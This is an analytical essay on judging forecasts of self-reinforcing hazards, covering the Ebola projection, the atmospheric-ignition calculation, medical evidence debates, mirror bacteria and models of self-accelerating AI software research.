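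The epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths in the three worst-affected countries, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The projection covered only Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had about 24,800 of the reported cases. As a prediction of what would happen, its figure of 550,000 reported cases in those two countries was 22 times too high.

Errors of this size are easy to make when something grows exponentially. The CDC expected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September, so reaching 550,000 by 20 January would have taken about six doublings, one every 18 days. If each doubling had taken twice as long, the total on 20 January would have been about 66,000.

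People did slow the spread by burying the dead more safely, isolating the sick and avoiding contact, while governments and aid organisations opened treatment centres. The CDC had modelled this possibility too. In its other main scenario, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone, and the epidemic was almost over by the same date in January.

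The CDC forecast 1.4 million cases if nobody did more. People did more, so the final count doesn't test the forecast. A low count would be expected if the response worked, but also if the model would have overshot anyway. There is some evidence for overshooting. Gerardo Chowell and colleagues reported in early 2015 that cases had grown exponentially across the region but slower than exponentially within many districts. Cases in Liberia were also falling before most of the American-built treatment units opened, so those units cannot have been the main cause of the decline, though changes in behavior could have been.

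Researchers can test parts of such a forecast by checking whether cases grew at the projected rate before the response began, and whether they kept growing where help arrived late. They can also estimate how much safer burials and isolation reduced transmission, and whether that explains the difference between projected and actual cases. Without such checks, a forecaster could claim that every predicted disaster that didn't happen was averted because people heeded the warning, and no outcome would count against the model.

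The figure of 1.4 million assumed that people would not change their behaviour. People usually become more careful when their neighbours are dying, whatever officials do, so the figure was never a sensible best guess. It was an argument for sending help quickly, so it should be judged partly on whether it supported the right decision.

### Why the atmosphere did not catch fire

Some self-reinforcing processes can never cross the threshold. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Robert Oppenheimer took a train from California to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe estimated that the bomb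 would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure, although nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report in 1946. Burning can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes without heating the next layer. Their "safety factor" is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of gain, and the fire goes out as long as this ratio is above 1.

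Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They supposed that nitrogen nuclei fuse in every collision hard enough to make them touch, and that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any likely version of the reaction could provide. Even so, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on the forum LessWrong that goes through the calculation, reports that the safety factor never falls below 1.6, which means that fusion replaces at most 63% of the energy lost, even at the worst temperature. The post adds that hot electrons also lose energy to passing light, which widens the margin.

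A factor of 1.6 would be uncomfortably small as the only protection, but it applies at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, and Bethe (1946) put the air around a bomb at about one million. The hot region would also have to be large. Helium nuclei from the fusions would travel about 57 metres through air, so a ball of at least that radius would have to be hot all the way through to keep their energy inside it. According to the LessWrong post, the first bomb test fell short of heating such a ball by about eight orders of magnitude.

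Bethe also made an argument based on stars. The centre of an ordinary star is about twenty times hotter than the air around a bomb, but the reactions there take millions of years. At a star's temperature, the most probable reactions would produce heat at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace what escapes from a small volume. A star keeps burning because its radiation takes a long time to get out. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars came from theory.

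Physicists kept checking as bombs became more powerful. In the 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and other nuclei, and the measurements showed it was less likely than Teller's group had assumed. When a magazine article revived the fear in 1975, Livermore ran new simulations, which its director described in a letter (Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*). The simulated explosion released 375 megatons in a fraction of a microsecond, with reaction rates far higher than the measured ones. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy.

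Batzel also gave an argument that doesn't depend on reaction rates. If all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused, and the matter and radiation then reached thermal equilibrium, the temperature would settle below about 17 million degrees, with over 99% of the energy in the radiation. That is too cool for nitrogen to keep fusing at a significant rate.

Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 analysis left out one reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction had no bearing on whether the air could ignite, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere worldwide.

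Ord is not sure that the wartime scientists managed the risk successfully. They worked in secret without outside review, and they wanted the bomb to succeed. He argues that the chance of a major calculation error should have been below 1%, and cites Castle Bravo as a later error in similar work. He suggests that an independent team could have analysed the problem. His criticism of the procedure is fair, but an error as large as Bravo's, a factor of two or three, could have eliminated only one of the two margins, the factor of 1.6. The bomb would still have been tens of millions of times short of the heat needed to start the fire.

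### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg propose a general way to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument in a risk assessment is sound. The assessment gives the probability of X if A is true, which they write as P(X|A). The probability that people actually want is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

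P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total risk is one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Because 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, making the original estimate more precise would barely change the total.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Long arguments have more steps that could be wrong. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, used about 30 steps to conclude that the annual risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

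The formula does not give the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. The example's figure of one in a thousand was an assumption, and the answer depends almost entirely on it.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

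Ord and colleagues concede that for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva whose safety they examined, we have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed. Retraction rates can't be used to estimate this, because they only measure how often arguments fail. A flaw in the argument also doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater. Five years after the New York collider began running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning about its safety. Earlier analysts had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

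Some critics say the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so the disaster is just as likely if one holds on to the pencil. The second term is therefore worth estimating only when there is a possible mechanism, such as Teller's loop of heat and fusion.

A second argument helps if it can still hold when the first fails. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists studying the Geneva collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They also argued that any black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. For black holes that neither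 evaporated nor stayed charged, they showed that any type able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But arguments that share an assumption can fail together, and the formula does not measure how independent they are.

The same reasoning lowers confident predictions of disaster. If an argument makes a catastrophe 99% likely but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe is 5% likely if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is about 80%. This is still high, because moderate doubts about an argument change a large probability by a much smaller factor than they change a tiny one.

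### Why famous warnings give no success rate

Counting these cases can overstate how often mechanistic forecasts are right about the main point. Szilard's chain reaction and the 1974 ozone warning are famous because they came true. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are correct. If people remember 90% of the correct warnings and 2% of the others, they will remember 45 successes and 19 failures. The warnings will seem to be right about 70% of the time, although only 5% were correct.

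A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster may later look like a false alarm, as the Ebola projection did to anyone who only compared its 1.4 million cases with the final count. People who tally past warnings have to decide how to classify such cases, and their decision can determine the result.

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 estimates of catastrophic risk, but they assessed the methods behind the estimates, not whether the predictions came true. Two other groups tried to judge outcomes and reached opposite conclusions. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment for the European Environment Agency in 2013, and found that only four were in fact false alarms. In 2011 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, compiled 26 past alarms that they considered similar to the one about global warming, and judged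 all of them false.

Hansen and Tickner started from cases that other people had already called false alarms, while Green and Armstrong chose cases that resembled a warning they rejected. Neither list is a fair sample of warnings, and both mix mechanistic forecasts with other kinds. An unbiased success rate would require a list compiled before the outcomes were known.

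## What evidence a mechanistic forecast should supply

Nobody has a reliable success rate for mechanistic forecasts, so people have to judge each one by its evidence. Philosophers of medicine have produced the most detailed arguments about how to do this, because doctors often have to decide whether knowing how a drug acts in the body is a good enough reason to prescribe it.

### Do doctors need to know the mechanism?

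Evidence-based medicine, a movement that took hold in the 1990s, ranks kinds of evidence by quality. It places randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, at or near the top, and either places reasoning from how the body works at the bottom or leaves it out.

Russo and Williamson (2007) objected to this in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*. They argued that to establish that A causes B, scientists need evidence that A and B go together and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Without a mechanism, the correlation may be spurious. For example, places with more storks can have more births, but storks don't cause births. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, Williamson (2019) restated the thesis more cautiously, saying that researchers "normally" need both kinds of evidence.

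The philosopher Jeremy Howick thinks this asks for too much. Ignaz Semmelweis showed in the 1840s that hand disinfection cut deaths from childbed fever, but most doctors rejected the finding, arguably because there was no germ theory to explain it. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, argues that many people died because doctors waited for a mechanism. Doctors also used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Williamson replied that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, which a good trial can provide. Howick answered that this would be circular, because the trial's result would then support itself.

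Unlike Semmelweis, who had a correlation but no mechanism, someone who forecasts an unprecedented hazard has a mechanism but no cases. On a strict reading of the Russo-Williamson thesis, which requires evidence of both correlation and mechanism, nobody could establish such a hazard in advance. However, *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, 2018), which Russo and Williamson co-wrote, accepts that a well-established mechanism can sometimes be good evidence for the correlation too. The forecast then rests entirely on the mechanism, so the mechanism's quality matters more than it does in medicine.

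### The arrhythmia trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors were widely prescribing drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients who took them. The investigators then randomly assigned these 1,727 patients to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo. In April 1989 they stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count of deaths.

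| Outcome after an average of 10 months | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

On the final count, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them.

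Much of the reasoning behind the drugs was correct. They suppressed extra beats, and the trial included only patients whose extra beats they had suppressed. Patients with extra beats also had a higher risk of death. But nobody had shown that suppressing the beats would remove that risk. The beats could have been a symptom of the damage that killed people, or the drugs could have had some other effect on the heart.

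Howick treats the case as a warning about mechanistic reasoning. Parkkinen and colleagues answer that doctors had relied on a plausible story about a mechanism without grading the evidence for it. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarises a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman that supports their answer. Experts disagreed about the drugs at the time. Bernard Lown, a leading advocate of the theory that extra heartbeats trigger sudden death, thought only a minority of patients needed treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether trials for approval should count deaths or only extra beats. The cardiologist who led it had support from drug companies and repeatedly cut off criticism of the theory. The agency accepted extra beats as the measure.

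So the weak link was visible before the drugs were sold, and careful grading of the evidence would probably have revealed it. Grading would not reveal every such failure. Parkkinen and colleagues describe a later drug, dalcetrapib, which improves the balance of cholesterol in the blood. The evidence for its mechanism was arguably good, but a randomised trial found no significant effect on heart disease.

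### When to trust a mechanism

Howick would accept mechanistic reasoning as evidence on two conditions. First, researchers must have identified the mechanisms linking the treatment to the outcome, with no obvious gaps, and must know how those mechanisms behave when someone intervenes. Second, they must allow for the mechanisms being complex and partly random. Bodies often don't respond as expected, and Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

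Some cases meet both conditions, such as radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Trials had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and simple mechanics implies that a wider airway makes breathing easier. When researchers then ran a trial to test this, breathing improved. Howick questions whether that trial was ethical, given how strong the reasoning already was.

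A claim supported by both a mechanism and observed outcomes can still be wrong if the evidence is weak. Hormone replacement therapy had a plausible mechanism for protecting women's hearts, and several studies found fewer deaths among women who took it. A large randomised trial then found more heart disease and strokes in the women who received it. In the earlier studies, women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones can't plausibly prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways, which could also explain the difference in deaths.

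Parkkinen and colleagues grade a claim by how confident the evidence should make us and by the quality of that evidence, meaning how unlikely further research is to change our confidence. A claim counts as established only if both are high. It is "provisionally established" if confidence is high but quality is moderate, and "arguable" or "speculative" if the combination is weaker. Three matching grades cover claims that the evidence counts against.

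They judge the quality of evidence by what research could show in principle, even if nobody will ever do that research. This matters for threshold hazards because nobody will start an epidemic to test a model, and the lack of a test doesn't make the existing evidence any better.

*Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading* criticises grading correlations and mechanisms separately, because trials already have assumptions about mechanisms built into them. In a famous trial of folic acid, researchers had women start taking the vitamin before they conceived, because the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes about four weeks into pregnancy. If the women had started at their first antenatal appointment, the trial would have found no benefit however many women took part. A null result is therefore informative only if researchers looked where the mechanism could produce an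 effect. Likewise, the harmless mpox imports before 2022 were weak evidence that the virus could not spread, because they had probably never reached the network in which it could.

### When a mechanism carries over

*Reinforced reasoning in medicine* quotes the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who points out that countless treatments make scientific sense and even work in animals but fail in people. To apply a result to a new population, researchers need some reason to think the two populations are alike in the ways that matter. Such a reason is hard to find, because if researchers knew everything about how a chemical affects humans, they wouldn't need to study rats, but without that knowledge they can't be sure that rats are a good guide. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

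Steel's solution is to compare only the stages where the two populations are likely to differ. Late stages are the most useful to compare, because any earlier difference that matters would also show up there. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould. They cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Exposed people had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase is similar in all of them, but mice then detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans don't. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as rats. Researchers could therefore conclude, without giving anyone the poison, that rats were the better guide to its effects in humans.

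Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, accepts that the method can help explain an effect people have already seen, such as the extra liver cancer. Khosrowi doubts that it helps much to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet, because the late stages don't exist in the new setting, so nobody can inspect them.

Forecasts of threshold hazards are of this second, harder kind. Forecasters can avoid the difficulty if the relevant properties don't depend on the setting, which is why Fermi could rely on a small pile. They can also test parts of the process separately, as the aflatoxin researchers did with human cells.

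Sometimes the change itself alters the mechanism. Steel describes a Malaysian village where an irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Everyone earned more at first. But two crops required faster harvesting, so landowners began renting machines, and the poorest villagers lost wages. Someone who understood the village's economy perfectly before the project could still have made the wrong forecast.

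### Six tests

The six tests below are a synthesis of these arguments and the earlier cases, and no scientific body has adopted them as a standard.

1. The forecaster states the threshold in a quantity that people can measure. An R of 1 qualifies, but "when the disease gets out of hand" does not.
2. Each link in the mechanism has its own evidence. The case for the arrhythmia drugs failed here.
3. Researchers have measured the quantity below the threshold, so that people know roughly how far away the threshold is.
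4. Someone has searched for processes that the model omits, especially ones that would oppose the growth or speed it up.
5. The forecaster can explain why measurements from one setting should hold in the new one.
6. The forecaster makes advance predictions that could count against the forecast, and at least some of them concern events short of the catastrophe.

| Test | Chicago pile, 1942 | Frisch and Peierls on the bomb, 1940 | Mpox forecast, 2020 |
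|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurable threshold | Yes, k | Yes, mass of uranium-235 | Yes, share of people immune |
| 2. Evidence for each link | Yes | No, they assumed the cross-section | Partly, the immune share in the 1980s was a guess |
| 3. Measured below the threshold | Yes, in smaller piles | No | Yes, R was about 0.3 |
| 4. Omitted processes sought | Yes, even nitrogen in the air | Partly, they ignored scattering | Partly, the model left out unequal contacts |
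| 5. Transfer justified | Yes, the same materials | Yes, nuclei behave alike in any lump | Weakly, from households in Zaire to other countries |
| 6. Risky predictions | Yes, the layer at which the reaction would start | Yes, a critical mass that new measurements could overturn | Yes, R above 1 where immunity was low |

Frisch and Peierls's forecast failed two tests, but they were still right that a bomb was possible. Failing a test is a reason to be less confident in a forecast, not proof that it is false. How much less confident depends on how many links the forecast needs. If it needs five independent links and each is 90% likely to hold, all five have about a 59% chance of holding.

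Passing all six tests would show that growth can start, but a forecast needs a separate argument for how much damage the growth will do. The Chicago pile and the Hiroshima bomb were both supercritical, but Fermi could control the pile by moving a strip of cadmium by hand.

A forecast of safety has to pass the same tests. The reassuring 1988 mpox forecast failed the second test on the most important point, immunity, which nobody had measured well. Confident claims of safety must also allow for model error.

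### How much evidence does a precaution need?

Whether to believe a forecast and whether to act on it are separate questions. Let p be the probability of the disaster if nobody acts, L the loss that a precaution would avoid, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C

or, rearranged, when p is above C/L. L covers only the loss that this precaution would prevent, which may be much smaller than the total damage.

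Suppose a ban would cost $1 billion and avoid a $50 billion loss. It is worth its cost if the probability of disaster is above 2%. Suppose also that a $10 million experiment could show reliably, and in time, whether the danger is real. If it is, the government imposes the ban and saves a net $49 billion. The experiment is therefore worth its cost if the probability is above about 1 in 5,000 ($10 million divided by $49 billion), which is roughly a hundredth of the probability needed to justify the ban.

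Someone who thinks a hazard is unlikely can therefore support research into it and oppose a ban without contradiction. The calculation assumes that the experiment is safe. If the experiment could start the disaster, the calculation should count that risk against running it.

The obvious objection is that multiplying a guessed probability by a large loss gives another guess. The two estimates of pandemic risk from influenza research, for example, differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. To avoid a $1 trillion loss, it would be worth spending up to $10 billion if the probability were 1 in 100, but only $1,000 if it were 1 in a billion. Beard and colleagues note that people's starting beliefs matter far more here than in most of science, because there is so little evidence to correct them. If the loss is human extinction, someone can set its value so high that almost any guessed probability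 would justify almost any precaution.

The objection is right about precise figures, but people can still use the rule by calculating C/L and asking whether the evidence puts p clearly above or below it. If C/L is low, a precaution may be justified even on a sceptic's estimate of p. If C/L is higher, the precaution may be justified on some reasonable estimates but not on others, and then it makes sense to pay for better measurements first, if there is time. Burdensome restrictions also affect people who never accepted the forecaster's guess, which is one reason the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to justify them publicly.

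### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to create mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in humans and in many animals and plants. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought that doing so was at least a decade away.

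Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check also depend on molecules fitting together. If mirror bacteria escaped most of these controls and found enough food, each cell would leave more than one descendant on average and the population would grow.

The warning passes the first test, because descendants per cell is a measurable quantity with a threshold at 1. The evidence for the individual links is uneven. Experiments have found that mirror-image proteins resist digestion and tend to provoke weak immune responses, and people born without certain immune defences can die from bacteria that hardly affect anyone else. Transferring these findings to mirror-image microbes is a weak point, because a single protein is much simpler than a living cell, and a patient who lacks one defence is only a rough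 guide to a healthy person facing an unfamiliar microbe.

The warning can't meet the third test directly, because measuring how a mirror bacterium grows would require making the organism the scientists want nobody to make. They looked for processes that could limit mirror bacteria, including starvation, and judged that these might not be enough. Researchers can also check some of the argument's predictions safely by using mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. If human immune cells reacted strongly to these molecules, the warning would be weaker.

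On Parkkinen and colleagues' scale, the claim that mirror bacteria would evade some important immune defences seems at least arguable. The claim that they would spread around the world and kill on a large scale is closer to speculative, because it depends on several further causal steps involving survival, food and transmission. The claim that mirror bacteria would be harmless has the same weakness, because nobody has measured their growth.

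Critics have objected mainly to the proposed response. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, compared it to banning the transistor out of concern about cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror life is a remote prospect and that work on mirror molecules should continue. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", the paper that issued the warning, also supported most of that work. It asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for their creation, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to draw the line, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life.

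The cost rule supports not building a living mirror cell, even if the estimated danger is fairly low. The main medical promise of mirror biology is in drugs that the body breaks down slowly, and chemists can make many of these without a living mirror organism. Banning the cell would therefore give up little and might prevent an enormous loss. It is harder to decide whether to restrict the larger molecular machines that would make such drugs cheaper but also bring a mirror cell closer. Restricting them could delay useful medicines, so that decision needs better evidence about the danger. Immune tests on harmless mirror molecules are an inexpensive way to get some of that evidence.

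## AI arguments that rest on self-accelerating research

In the AI argument closest to a chain reaction, a better AI system does better AI research, which produces a still better system. The mathematician I. J. Good published this idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

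Good described a loop but no threshold. If each improvement is only half as large as the one before, the improvements add up to a finite total, like the generations of a subcritical chain reaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, took up this problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he compared self-improving AI with a nuclear pile. For AI, the quantity that corresponds to k is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement a system gets by using its added ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky had no measurement of this return. He drew much of his evidence from other fields, such as the evolution of the human brain, where he saw no sign of steeply diminishing returns.

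### Szilard as a warning about AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell retells the story of Rutherford and Szilard in *Human Compatible* (2019) to caution people who say that human-level AI will never arrive. Yudkowsky made similar use of Fermi's 1939 estimate of 10% in a 2017 essay, noting that Fermi himself ran the first pile three years later. Ord offers the history of the bomb to people developing AI and other powerful technologies, but "not as a map". He expects many differences, such as companies taking the place of governments at war.

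These stories show that leading experts can be confidently wrong about their own field, but not how often, since people mostly remember the cases in which the outsider was right. Russell's version also omits that in 1933 Szilard had a sound conditional argument but knew of no element that met its condition. The first reactor didn't run until nine years later. The AI argument is also conditional: progress will accelerate itself if the returns to research are high enough. Somebody has to measure AI research to find out whether they are, because no fact about uranium can settle it.

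Fermi could rely on a splitting uranium nucleus releasing the same number of neutrons, on average, in every pile. AI forecasters have no such constant, because the returns to research depend on which problems researchers are working on and can change as the easy ones run out.

### Deriving the threshold

Let S be the level of AI software, defined as how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of computer chips. Let R be the research input, meaning the amount of effort that goes into improving the software. A simple model makes the growth rate of S equal to

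R^a × S^(−b)

The exponent a describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. Now suppose AI systems do all of it. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. With units chosen to make R equal to S, the growth rate becomes

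S^a × S^(−b) = S^(a − b)

As the software improves, growth speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller. The threshold is therefore at r = a/b = 1.

The ratio r = a/b is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research input, because steady growth requires R^a to rise as fast as S^b. It corresponds to the multiplication factor k, since one doubling of software doubles research input, which then produces r more doublings of software.

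The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and keeps a at 0.7.

| b | r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 26 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 5 weeks | 1 year 11 months |

At r = 1.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 31 months. That can't happen, so the model must fail before then. The value of r alone also doesn't determine the speed. With a = 1.4 and b = 1, r is again 1.4, but ten doublings take only 15 months.

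A chain reaction in a pile with k = 0.7 dies out almost at once, whereas software with r = 0.7 keeps improving at a slowing rate. Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement, which would be fast even if it took ten years. Feedback below the threshold also amplifies progress from other sources. If a company buys enough chips to double its research input, then at r = 0.7 its software doubles 0.7 times. That improvement raises the research input again and produces another 0.49 doublings, then 0.34, and so on. The total is 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or about 2.3 doublings, compared with 0.7 without the feedback.

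The threshold is higher if people still do part of the work. If each doubling of software multiplies total research input by only √2, the growth rate is proportional to S^(a/2 − b), and r has to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate.

### Estimates of r

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) sets out the usual way to estimate r, which is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Some of the best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers log their tests of each proposed change. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated its r at about 0.8. Their estimates for other kinds of software were mostly above 1, with wide error ranges.

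For language models, another Epoch AI team found in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Calculating r also requires the growth rate of research input. If the number of researchers doubled every 12 months, r would be 12/8, or 1.5, with a range of 0.9 to 2.4. But researchers also use chips for experiments, and AI companies have added chips faster than staff. If chips were the input that mattered and their number doubled every 6 months, r would be 6/8, or 0.75. So r can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on what counts as research input.

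In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research staff and concluded that r is probably above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) extends their work and gives r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and calls the estimate speculative.

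Two later pieces of work suggest that such estimates tend to be too high. Davidson considers algorithms that help more when a training run uses more computing power. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the computing power of its 2025 model. To match its performance, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 3.3 times as much computing power as the new ones. At the 2025 scale, the advantage would have been only 2.5-fold, and this is the relevant figure for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

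Davidson thinks the correction is small and unlikely to slow an explosion significantly, but it could matter if r is close to 1. Measured in doublings, a 2.5-fold gain is about 24% smaller than a 3.3-fold gain, so these numbers would lower an estimate of r from 1.2 to 0.9. He asks AI companies to publish data that would show how large the correction is.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates the sources of efficiency gains by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, so data supplied about two thirds of the progress, counted in doublings. AI systems can help filter data, but some of the improvement comes from collecting more data, which extra researchers on the same chips may not be able to speed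 up. The experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so the shares may differ for frontier models.

### Do ideas get too hard to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that improvements become harder to find as a field uses up its easy ones. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

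This shows that b is above zero, but an explosion is ruled out only if b is larger than a. For chips, research effort doubled about four times while the transistor count doubled about 21 times, which gives an r of about 5. That is far above the threshold, even though the research effort required rose steeply. For the American economy as a whole, the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of only about 0.3. Diminishing returns can occur with r above or below the threshold, so Thorstad's argument needs an estimate of r for AI software.

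He has a stronger case for doubting that fast growth would continue for long. Any task has a best possible program for a given chip, and improvements must shrink as software approaches it. An r of 1.4 today does not show how far away that limit is.

### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the supply of chips is fixed, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

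Suppose research input is the square root of labour times experiments, so that the two matter equally. If software doubles while the number of experiments stays the same, labour doubles but research input rises only by a factor of 1.4. This is half a doubling, so the threshold moves to r = 2, above Forethought's median.

People who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training a given model takes half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. Labour and experiments then both double, and the threshold returns to 1. The counterargument is that researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current one. That size keeps growing, so the number of useful experiments may not rise.

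Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether researchers can substitute for computing power. They could readily do so when computing power was counted directly, but when it was counted relative to the size of the best models, extra researchers were of little use without more of it. The data did not show which version was right. Davidson's scale-dependent algorithms make the objection somewhat stronger, because researchers can't find an improvement in small experiments if it appears only in large ones.

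Training time is a separate limit, because training a leading model can take months and adding researchers doesn't directly speed up a run. But software that is ten times as efficient can cut a 90-day run to nine days and produce an equally good model, so companies could shorten their runs if they accepted a smaller gain from each. Slow steps like training act like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, which kept the reaction slow enough for operators to follow. As in the pile, this protection lasts only while the loop can't sustain itself without the slow steps.

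### Fast progress in 2026

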